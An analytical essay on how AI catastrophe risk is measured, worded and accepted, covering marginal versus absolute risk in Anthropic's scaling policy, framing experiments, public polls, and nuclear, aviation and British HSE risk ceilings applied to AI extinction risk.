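In AI safety policies, the most important comparison of this kind is marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what would exist without it. The comparison is sensible because a chatbot that repeats a textbook's description of a poison adds little danger when anyone can buy the textbook. But "what would exist without it" can mean several things, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains at least three versions of this baseline.

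One baseline for comparison is a fixed date. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic asks whether a model can replace rare specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. In a footnote, Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

Past progress is another point of comparison. Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on whether AI is advancing at twice the expected rate and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. A footnote explains that if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the rate means 81-fold growth (two years' progress in one), not 18-fold. In July the company clarified that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors were slowing it down by as much. Progress would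 then be much faster than it would be without those tools, but no faster than in the past.

Marginal risk is measured against other developers' systems. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack would be 1 in 10,000 with only the 2023 models, is 10 in 10,000 with the models now on sale, and would rise to 11 in 10,000 with a new model. The new model's developer can accurately report a 10% increase, even though the chance would be eleven times what it would be with only the 2023 models.

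The total can keep growing in this way. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and each new model, from whichever company, raises it by a tenth, then after 24 releases it is

0.1% × 1.1^24 ≈ 1%.

No developer added more than a tenth to the risk it found, but together they multiplied it by ten.

When models can substitute for one another, the marginal figures can even be zero. Suppose five companies sell models that could each help a terrorist build a virus, and having at least one available raises the yearly chance of an attack from 0.01% to 1%. Withdrawing any one model would change nothing, because a terrorist could use another. All five companies can therefore truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the industry has raised the danger a hundredfold.

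*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes ordinary risk management as first setting criteria for acceptable risk and later judging risks against them. The risk posed by rivals' latest models is a poor criterion, because the permitted risk rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model. US nuclear regulators also set their safety goal as a share of a background risk, but most of that background comes from dangers unrelated to reactors.

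### Anthropic's two measures and the developers' reply

To deal with this problem, Anthropic also assesses what it calls absolute risk, the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. In the example of the five companies, the marginal risk is zero but the absolute risk is 1% a year. Mowshowitz welcomed the use of both measures in the August report. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the arrangement lets the company signal its view of the risk from the whole industry.

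"Absolute" is a confusing name for this measure, because the measure describes a hypothetical industry. The real risk is higher if other companies have weaker safeguards than Anthropic. In its policy, Anthropic also uses "absolute risk" for the danger that remains after its own safeguards, which is closer to the ordinary meaning.

Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise for a reason other developers could also give. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

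The reply is sound for a single company acting alone. In the five-company example, one company that withdrew its model would give up revenue and influence without preventing an attack. But all five can make the same argument, and the risk stays at 1% until someone makes them stop together. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem and says that outside bodies should probably judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers.

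In the meantime, the company has set conditions on its own use of the argument. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If it decides that the risk across the industry is high and goes ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and an explanation of how that comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. These conditions would let outsiders see when the company was relying on the argument, but none limits how high the total risk may go.

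The policy's definition also refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but those risks are partly avoidable, since a company that releases a stronger model gives its competitors a reason to hurry. The argument for this comparison is weakest for a developer that is clearly ahead, because nobody else would soon create the same danger. Anthropic accepts this, and commits to delaying development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model able to automate AI research. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic concedes that it will often not know whether it is in that position, and the commitment lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

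## Whether wording changes what people will accept

Changing how large a risk seems matters in practice only if it changes what people will accept, and it may not. Someone whose estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rises from 1% to 5% may have already refused the risk at 1%, or may want the benefits enough to accept it at 5%. Acceptance also differs from worry, since a nervous passenger may still board a plane, and from support for a policy, since a relaxed passenger may still want stricter safety rules.

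### What drives acceptance besides probability

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk Americans already accepted. For each activity, he compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the benefit, which he estimated from what people spent on it or earned from it. For a similar benefit, people seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones that others imposed on them, such as electricity generation. The risk they accepted also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people accepted about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

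Both figures are rough. Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions. Starr also assumed that people are content with the risks they live with.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly what risks they would accept in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). In the study, 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic group, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, then said whether each risk was acceptable at its current level or how many times safer the activity would have to be. They thought most of the risks were too high, which contradicts Starr's assumption.

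Participants also rated each hazard on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it can kill many people at once and how much they dread it. These ratings helped predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit. Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but participants rated nuclear power as imposed, dreaded and potentially catastrophic, and were much more relaxed about X-rays. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the ratings can't prove that dread makes people reject a technology, since opposing a technology may also lead people to dread it.

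An AI catastrophe would probably score badly on nearly all nine characteristics, so people may insist on a much lower probability than they would for a familiar, voluntary risk. Wording could also affect acceptance by changing how much dread people feel, even if the perceived probability stays the same. "Loss of control" and "AI kills all humans" inspire different amounts of dread, and a comparison with nuclear war may transfer some of the dread people feel about nuclear weapons to AI.

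### Probability neglect

If an outcome is frightening enough, people may hardly consider its probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect in a 2002 article of that name. He argued that strong emotions make people focus on how bad an outcome would be and demand government action against very unlikely dangers.

The best-known evidence is a 2001 study in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a 1% or a 99% chance of something unpleasant. To avoid losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 at the lower chance and $18 at the higher one. To avoid a painful electric shock, the typical amounts were $7 and $10, an increase of less than half for a 99-fold increase in the chance.

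Fear may not fully explain why people neglect probability. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply a sum of money by a probability but have no obvious way to do the same with an electric shock. They found that people also paid little attention to probability when considering unemotional goods, but paid more when prompted to think about what the goods were worth in money. If they are right, a clearer presentation could reduce the neglect.

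People can give the same answer to two probabilities without neglecting the difference between them. Someone who would accept at most a 1 in a million chance of extinction should reject a 1% chance and a 10% chance equally firmly. To test whether this person pays attention to probability, a researcher would have to offer chances both below and above that limit.

### Experiments in which wording changed choices

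In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave better long-term odds, but 10 in 100 patients died during or soon after the operation, compared with none for radiation. When the researchers described the outcomes by how many patients survived, 18% of people chose radiation, but 44% did when the same outcomes were described by how many died. Both descriptions used exact figures, so replacing words with numbers does not remove every effect of wording.

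Describing a probability in words can have similar effects. In a 1999 study by Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, most people recommended a migraine treatment when told there was "some possibility" that it would help, but only a minority did when told its success was "quite uncertain". People thought the two phrases meant about the same probability.

In *Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust*, Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota (2020) tested the same idea with a hazard. They had 55 people, recruited through a university, play a landslide expert deciding whether to evacuate an area. Each participant made 48 decisions, half after a negative phrase such as "unlikely" and half after a positive one such as "a small probability", and learned after each decision whether a landslide had followed. Participants gained 20 points for a correct evacuation and lost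 5 for a needless one. If they didn't evacuate, they lost 50 points if there was a landslide and none if there wasn't.

| Phrases | Failed to evacuate before a landslide | Evacuated needlessly | Points lost through errors, per 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 17% | About 635 |
| Positive | 6% | 31% | About 455 |

Participants were therefore more cautious after positive phrases, and although they made more mistakes overall (37% against 28%), they finished with more points. This follows from the rules of the game. If p is the chance of a landslide, evacuating is the better choice when

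20p − 5(1 − p) > −50p,

which means when p is above 1/15, or about 6.7%. Three of the four probabilities in the game were above that level, so extra caution paid off. If a needless evacuation had cost as much as a missed landslide, the negative phrases would have produced the better results. Positive phrases for an AI catastrophe might likewise make people more willing to delay a system, but whether that would be an improvement depends on what the delay would cost.

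Before the game, participants gave similar probabilities for the two sets of phrases, which suggests that the wording affected their decisions directly rather than by changing their estimates. The evidence for this is not strong, because a study of 55 people could easily miss a modest difference in estimates. Participants also played only for points, and all of them saw both kinds of phrase. They did take probability into account, since they evacuated more often as it rose.

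Wording mattered less for the phrases that describe the lowest probabilities, which are the most relevant to AI. In a separate test with 100 people, Juanchich and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in which outcome "exceptionally unlikely" and its positive counterparts drew attention to. A company might still benefit from replacing "very unlikely" with "a very small probability", because when forecasters used positive phrases, participants trusted them more and blamed them less for a disaster. But participants found the negative phrases more useful for making a decision, perhaps because these sound more like advice.

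### An experiment in which framing made little difference

In a much larger experiment, people's decisions about existential risks hardly changed with the framing. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three unnamed disasters so as to minimise the chance that any of them happened. Humanity survives only if it survives all three, so its chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

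This makes the worst risks more important than they look. Suppose that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one disaster and a 40% chance of surviving another. With the same budget, it could raise the first chance to 9% or the second to 80%. The second option looks far better, but the overall chances of survival are

0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6% with the first option, and 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2% with the second.

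Participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. They paid more attention to how much each project would achieve than to how dangerous the situation already was, which is a partial form of probability neglect.

One group read how far each project would reduce the chance of a disaster, and another read how far it would increase the chance of avoiding one. A third group also saw the factor by which the project would multiply the chance of avoiding the disaster, which should have made the best choice easier to find. All three groups made the same kinds of mistake. Elga and colleagues also report that the average allocation was identical in every group, but this was inevitable because the three shares always add up to 100% and so average a third whatever people choose. Better evidence that the groups chose similarly is that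 their allocations to the individual projects were correlated at 0.83 to 0.90, and that a statistical method designed for shares found no significant effect of the framing.

The new framings may even have made the decisions slightly worse, since the correlation between participants' allocations and the best ones was 0.74 in the first group but 0.52 in the other two. The multiplying factors also confused people. In the group that saw them, 59% failed a comprehension check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

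The results of the landslide and budget experiments are compatible. The landslide players decided whether to evacuate based on a vague phrase, so a hint about what to do could influence them a lot. In the budget experiment, people had exact figures and a hard calculation, and none of the descriptions gave them the result. Accepting or refusing an AI risk is more like deciding whether to evacuate, so wording could plausibly affect it, but neither experiment concerned AI.

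### Messages about AI

Studies of AI messages have mostly compared different dangers instead of different ways to state one probability. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either AI destroying humanity, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how large their impact would be.

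The headlines about existential risk raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently change ratings of immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* summarises Hoes and Gilardi's findings as showing that people worry more about present risks. But the main measures were estimates, and someone can think misinformation much more likely than extinction and still fear extinction more. Two of the experiments also asked about policies or a petition, but Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on the three ratings. They did not ask what level of risk people would accept.

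People can also believe a message without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Respondents repeatedly saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

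This method measures relative persuasiveness. Respondents have to reject something in every round, so a message can finish last and still persuade many people. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work in advocacy and campaigning, attribute the result partly to people's reluctance to think about death and partly to their lack of personal experience with an AI takeover. Both explanations are plausible, but the test did not check either. People might also find a message about extinction unpersuasive because they think extinction is unlikely or that a petition would do nothing to prevent it. The test took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation thread, which showed that existential warnings can attract attention, whether or not they lead to action.

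An audience that hears the arguments at length may change its estimates more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a March 2026 event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, was the speaker, and Kestin raised counterarguments. In both surveys, 89 people estimated the chance that AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and their average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

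These people had chosen to attend, and only about half the audience completed both surveys. Some may have given higher answers because they had just heard a persuasive speaker. The median is much higher than the 5% that AI researchers gave to a similar question, partly because Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Each range also had a verbal label, so the survey could not separate the effects of words and numbers. The lowest option was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)", which put a 4% chance in the same category as no chance.

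Before the event, 93% of survey participants agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Only 57% had put the probability at 40% or more, so at least 36% gave a lower estimate and still considered the risk a priority. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85% during the event. Participants did not have to decide whether AI companies should be allowed to take the risk.

### What chance people would accept

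*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians that comes closest to answering this question directly. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Many of them would presumably also refuse a 1% risk for the smaller benefits that a single new model might bring.

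Someone's refusal of a 1% risk doesn't show the highest risk they would accept, which might be 0.1% or zero. Respondents may also take "1%" to mean little more than "small". If they were asked for the highest chance they would accept, their answers could be as sensitive to format and examples as answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's questions about extinction were.

In the same survey, 80% supported a ten-year delay in advanced AI development if it cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. This measures what people would give up for safety, not whether they would accept the remaining 0.5%, and answers to the first question suggest that many would not. Noetel also reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. A respondent could agree because they want strict inspections of AI companies, without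 having any death rate in mind.

After the September 2026 dispute, pollsters asked people about the level of risk, their worry and policy, but not what probability of catastrophe they would accept. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll of 2,064 US adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed on 30 September.

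| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate | Perceived risk, in words |
| Politico | Future development | 48% pause, 31% continue | Policy support |
| Quinnipiac | Possible threat to human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned | Worry |
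| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose | Policy support |
| Quinnipiac | Pace of development, with four options | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Policy support |

People's risk estimates and level of worry don't reliably predict what they will support. In the Politico poll, 63% thought the risk was at least moderate but only 48% wanted a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk but did not choose a pause. In the Quinnipiac poll, support for safety standards was 13 percentage points higher than concern about human survival, so at least 13% of respondents supported the standards without being concerned about survival.

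The options in a question probably matter too. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans chose a pause when the alternative was to continue. In another poll, where they could also choose to slow down, only 30% chose to stop. The polls used different samples and wording, and Politico's pause option described AI as already "good enough", so the options may not explain the whole gap. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. A politician who cites the 48% as support for a complete halt may be counting people who would have preferred a slowdown.

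Political views also shape the answers. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and is 44% among conservatives. Both groups have had access to the same warnings, so their wording alone cannot explain the change.

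Differences between groups offer only weak evidence that higher estimates make people want slower development. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, surveyed 400 US voters and 120 AI experts about 18 risks. The voters thought the risks were more likely and more harmful than the experts did, and more of them wanted to slow development. But the experts have careers in the field, which could influence both their estimates and their preferences.

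### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have varied only the wording of an AI catastrophe's probability and measured whether people accepted the risk. Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell participants that independent reviewers have estimated the chance that a planned AI system will kill most of humanity within ten years. They would randomly assign each participant one wording of the estimate, and give everyone the same description of the system's benefits and of how uncertain the estimate is.

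| Version | How it states the chance |
|---|---|
| Negative phrase | It is very unlikely |
| Positive phrase | There is a very small chance |
| Percentage | 0.1% |
| 1-in-X format | 1 in 1,000 |
| Negative phrase with number | It is very unlikely (0.1%) |
| Positive phrase with number | There is a very small chance (0.1%) |
| Comparison | About the chance that an average American dies on the roads in ten years |

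The first question should be whether the developer may go ahead, with three possible answers: yes, without further safety work (an acceptable risk in the strict sense); yes, but only if it keeps reducing the risk where practicable (a tolerable risk); or no (a risk that people refuse). Questions about estimated probability, worry and policy should come afterwards, because asking for an estimate first would make people turn the words into numbers before they decided.

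Some groups should read a figure of 10% or 1 in a million instead. If acceptance barely changes across that range, either people are neglecting the probability or the highest risk they would accept lies outside the range. If acceptance changes, the researchers can compare the effect of wording with the effect of the size of the risk. They might find, for example, that a positive phrase reduces acceptance as much as a tenfold increase in probability.

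If about half of the participants accept the risk, the study would need around 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups. Testing the seven versions in the table would therefore take about 11,000 people, roughly as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited, and testing the extra probabilities would take several thousand more.

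Comparing the two versions that combine a phrase with a number would be the most informative. If people gave the same estimate in both but accepted the risk less often after "a very small chance", the wording would be affecting acceptance directly. If both acceptance and estimates differed only between the versions without numbers, the wording would probably be changing acceptance by changing people's estimates, and a developer could remove most of the effect by publishing the number.

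## The case for a fixed ceiling, as in nuclear power and aviation

If wording can sway people's decisions about a risk, a company that describes its own risk can influence whether people accept it. A numerical limit set in advance would reduce that influence. A public authority would decide what yearly chance of a given harm is too high, then compare every developer's estimate with that figure, regardless of how the developer described the risk. Regulators have long limited the risks of reactors, chemical plants and aircraft in roughly this way.

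A fixed ceiling on risk is called a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a threshold makes it harder for a company with a model ready to sell to persuade itself that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable. The company also has to act on its risk estimates, adding safeguards and estimating again whenever an estimate exceeds the threshold. A threshold limits risk without prescribing safeguards, so developers can switch to better ones as they find them.

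A fixed ceiling would also stop the gradual rise that marginal risk permits. In the earlier example, each new model raises the yearly risk by a tenth, starting from 0.1%. A ceiling of 0.2% would allow seven releases and block the eighth, even though the eighth would raise the risk by the same proportion as the others.

The argument for having a public authority set the limit is that a company profits from a release, while most of the people it endangers have no say. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set it, and Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want them to do so through democratic processes. Regulators would probably choose a number, since Koessler and colleagues found that verbal thresholds, such as "only proceed if risk is deemed low", are very uncommon in regulation. AI companies' verbal ratings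 work much like these thresholds.

### The US nuclear safety goals

In 1954 Congress required nuclear regulators to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the phrase. For two decades officials relied on cautious design and put no number on the risk that remained. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Congress created in 1974, began work on numerical goals after a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), its expert advisory committee recommended such goals within two months and drafted a trial set in 1980. The NRC then held two workshops with people from industry, universities and public interest groups, published a proposal for comment, and tested a revised version for two years. It adopted the final goals in August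 1986.

The goals start from a principle in words, that individuals should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health" from a nuclear plant. Two numerical objectives give it content:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

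The NRC thought 0.1% was low enough that people living near a plant would have no special reason to worry about it. It added that a somewhat higher share would not necessarily be significant, so the figure reflects a judgment about where to set the limit, not the point at which harm begins. Many in the industry had argued for 1%.

Guidance for new types of reactor, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, expresses the objectives as annual probabilities per plant of 1 in 2 million for prompt death and 1 in 500,000 for fatal cancer. Each is 0.1% of the corresponding background risk, which must therefore be about 1 in 2,000 a year for accidents and 1 in 500 for cancer.

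Engineers cannot check a 1-in-2-million chance of death directly, so the NRC worked backwards to events they can analyse. It uses a target of less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for severe damage to the core. For a large release of radioactive material before the neighbours can evacuate, the target is less than 1 in 100,000, a figure the staff chose because existing studies suggested that it would keep the risk of prompt death within the goal. The figures fit together like this:

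1/10,000 (core damage) × 1/10 (early release, given core damage) × 1/20 (death of a nearby person, given the release) = 1/2,000,000.

The 1/20 is not an official target. It is the chance of death that the other figures leave room for.

Another target failed because nobody could define the event it covered. In 1986 the NRC proposed limiting the chance of a "large release" to 1 in a million per reactor-year, without saying how large. Its staff spent years trying to define the term, found that any definition would make the target far stricter than the health objectives, and gave up in 1993. A ceiling on "AI catastrophe" or "loss of control" would have the same problem if regulators set the number before defining the event.

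The NRC judges each plant by detailed regulations and uses these numerical goals to help decide whether those regulations are strict enough. In 1990 it decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. In the American precedent, therefore, the ceiling guides the people who write the rules, and operators do not have to show that they meet it.

### Britain's three bands

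Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace and industrial safety, uses two limits instead of one. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sorts risks into three bands by the yearly chance that a hazard kills a given member of the public.

| Band | Individual risk per year | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons |
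| Tolerable | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and review it periodically |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Maintain good practice, and take any further measures that are reasonably practicable |

For workers, who have some choice about the risk and are paid for their work, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. In 1981 Chauncey Starr, who had earlier estimated accepted risks from accident statistics, proposed an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 for American reactors, the same as Britain's limit for the public, arguing that people normally accept such risks in daily life.

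HSE uses risk bands because no single principle works well alone. If regulators only compared costs with benefits, they could let a company impose any risk on a few people as long as enough others gained. The upper limit prevents this by giving everyone a minimum level of protection. But if regulators used only that limit, an operator just below it would have no reason to improve, so HSE also requires operators to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

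Under ALARP, an operator has to identify what more it could do to reduce the risk, and do it unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, shows how to calculate this. It values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, so a safety valve that would save an average of 0.1 lives over the life of a plant is worth about £165,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would let the operator refuse to pay more than that, but under ALARP it may have to pay several times as much. For risks close to the upper limit, the guidance mentions a factor of ten, which would raise the figure to £1.65 million.

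The upper limits rarely matter because most industries are much safer than the limits require. In 1999–2000 a British construction worker's risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. Public concern can also lead to action on risks far below the limits. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in the late 1990s, but HSE took action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and endangering their tenants. An AI developer under such a system could not stop working on safety once a result came in just below the ceiling.

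### Aviation's one in a billion

The best-known aviation limit is even lower. As Koessler and colleagues report, the US Federal Aviation Administration said in 1988 that "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Campos and colleagues convert this into one such failure per 114,155 years of continuous flight:

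1,000,000,000 hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 114,155 years.

They describe the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour too broadly, as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. It applies to failures of the aircraft, and a pilot can fly a sound aircraft into a mountain. If one two-hour flight in four million crashes, there is a crash every 8 million flight-hours, which is 125 times the one-in-a-billion rate.

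A limit per hour suits aviation because the harm from a crash is roughly the same however many other aircraft are flying. It would suit AI badly, because if a billion people each used a model for an hour a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would allow one a day on average. For a harm that could affect everyone, a regulator has to limit the total chance per year, however much people use the technology.

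To make the comparison fair, we can treat humanity as the passengers on a single aircraft that never lands. A 1% yearly chance of extinction is then about 1 in 876,000 per hour, more than 1,100 times the aviation limit.

### Individual risk from AI

The British limits are easier to apply to AI, because each person's risk of dying in an extinction equals the chance of extinction. If that chance is about 1% a year, every person alive bears a risk 100 times the level HSE considers unacceptable and 10,000 times the level it considers broadly acceptable. Under the British rules, no promised benefit would normally justify such a risk.

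Other estimates lead to other verdicts. The table spreads each estimate evenly over its period.

| Estimate of extinction by AI | Yearly chance | Compared with 1 in 10,000 | British band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% in ten years | Over 1 in 95 | Over 100 times | Unacceptable |
| Tournament experts: 3% by 2100 | About 1 in 2,600 | About 4 times | Unacceptable |
| Superforecasters: 0.38% by 2100 | About 1 in 20,000 | About half | Tolerable, if ALARP |
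| Public survey in the 1-in-X format: 1 in 30 million by 2100 | About 1 in 2.3 billion | About 1/230,000 | Broadly acceptable |

A ceiling would therefore narrow the argument about AI to whose risk estimate the regulator should believe, a question that evidence can at least help to answer.

Regulators would also have to decide whether the ceiling covers each company or the whole industry. Someone who lives beside a reactor is usually at risk from only one plant, so a limit per plant protects them. With AI, everyone is exposed to the risk from every developer. If 20 developers each posed a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and the risks were independent, everyone would face a total risk of about 1 in 500 a year. A regulator could instead set a single ceiling and divide it among the developers. The NRC's advisers supported a similar approach in 1985, agreeing that no single issue or accident should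 account for more than about 10% of any objective. If the same rule applied to companies under a total ceiling of 1 in 10,000, each could pose a risk of at most 1 in 100,000.

Below the ceiling, ALARP would apply, but it is not obvious how to apply it to extinction. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that in a standard assessment, which combines probability with severity, an existential catastrophe seems to have infinite severity. Even a negligible chance of it would then count as an infinite risk, and no developer could ever release anything. They suggest using ALARP to avoid this problem, because it lets a developer go ahead once the burden of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

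This solves less than it seems to. If the severity really is infinite, then any reduction in the chance of extinction is worth an infinite amount, and no cost can be disproportionate to it. ALARP helps only if regulators put a finite value on extinction. They could count just the people now alive, at HSE's 2008 figure:

8 billion × £1.65 million = £13,200 trillion.

Cutting the yearly chance by 1 in a million would then be worth £13.2 billion a year, and a developer near the ceiling might have to spend up to ten times that. Few safety measures are likely to cost that much, though a long delay might. So ALARP would still be very demanding for AI even if regulators gave no weight to future generations.

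### Societal risk and the 1 in 800 billion

An individual limit takes no account of how many people die together, and the American goals do not either. The NRC's goal for society is to keep the risk from nuclear power comparable to or below that of competing ways to generate electricity, but this goal has no number of its own. The NRC's advisers pointed out in 1985 that even the cancer objective limits individual risk, since it does not depend on how many people live nearby.

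Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) proposes to treat a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed studies of the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable.

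Engineers extend such a criterion with a frequency-severity curve, which gives the highest tolerable frequency for accidents of each size. HSE's guidance for chemical sites assumed that the frequency should fall in inverse proportion to the number of deaths, N:

highest tolerable frequency = (1/5,000) × (50/N) = 0.01/N a year.

An accident that kills at least 1,000 people may then happen at most once in 100,000 years. For 8 billion deaths the limit is

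0.01 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800 billion a year.

That rate equals one extinction in about 800 billion years, nearly 60 times the age of the universe. A 1% yearly chance of extinction is eight billion times as high.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is not a credible safety standard because it extends a political decision about one group of industrial sites to a disaster 160 million times larger. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. It is not a firm limit for chemical plants either. About 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it in later estimates, and the withdrawn guidance said it was not HSE's policy to force operators to reduce purely societal risks.

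The slope of the line is also a choice, and over such a distance a small change in it has a huge effect. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed giving extra weight to accidents that cause many early deaths, by raising the number of deaths to the power of 1.2. With that exponent the limit becomes

(1/5,000) × (50/8,000,000,000)^1.2 ≈ 1 in 35 trillion a year,

about 44 times stricter. Some would want a steeper line still for extinction, to allow for future generations. Others would object to any extra weight for large accidents, and HSE's guidance notes that research had questioned it.

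The two British criteria also conflict badly when applied to an event that would kill everyone. The individual limit would tolerate a yearly chance of extinction of up to 1 in 10,000, while the extended societal limit would tolerate only 1 in 800 billion, 80 million times smaller. No developer could demonstrate that its risk was below the second limit. The first is surely too lax on its own, since a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means 800,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator could reasonably treat 1 in 10,000 as the loosest ceiling worth considering and set the actual ceiling well below it. Neither criterion determines how far below, so that would need a new political decision, as Canvey Island did.

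HSE also believes that society rejects some hazards, however unlikely, because their consequences are too extreme. If extinction is one of those consequences, no ceiling above zero would be acceptable.

### Proposals for AI

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They did not have to use probabilities, and most developers with thresholds have defined them by what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues want a company or regulator to set a risk threshold first. It would then trace how an AI system could cause the harm, and work out which capabilities would push the risk above the threshold and which safeguards would bring it back down. Day-to-day decisions would rely mostly on those capabilities, because companies can test them more reliably than they can estimate the risk. Moving from risk to capabilities in this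 way resembles the NRC's step from deaths near a plant to damage inside it.

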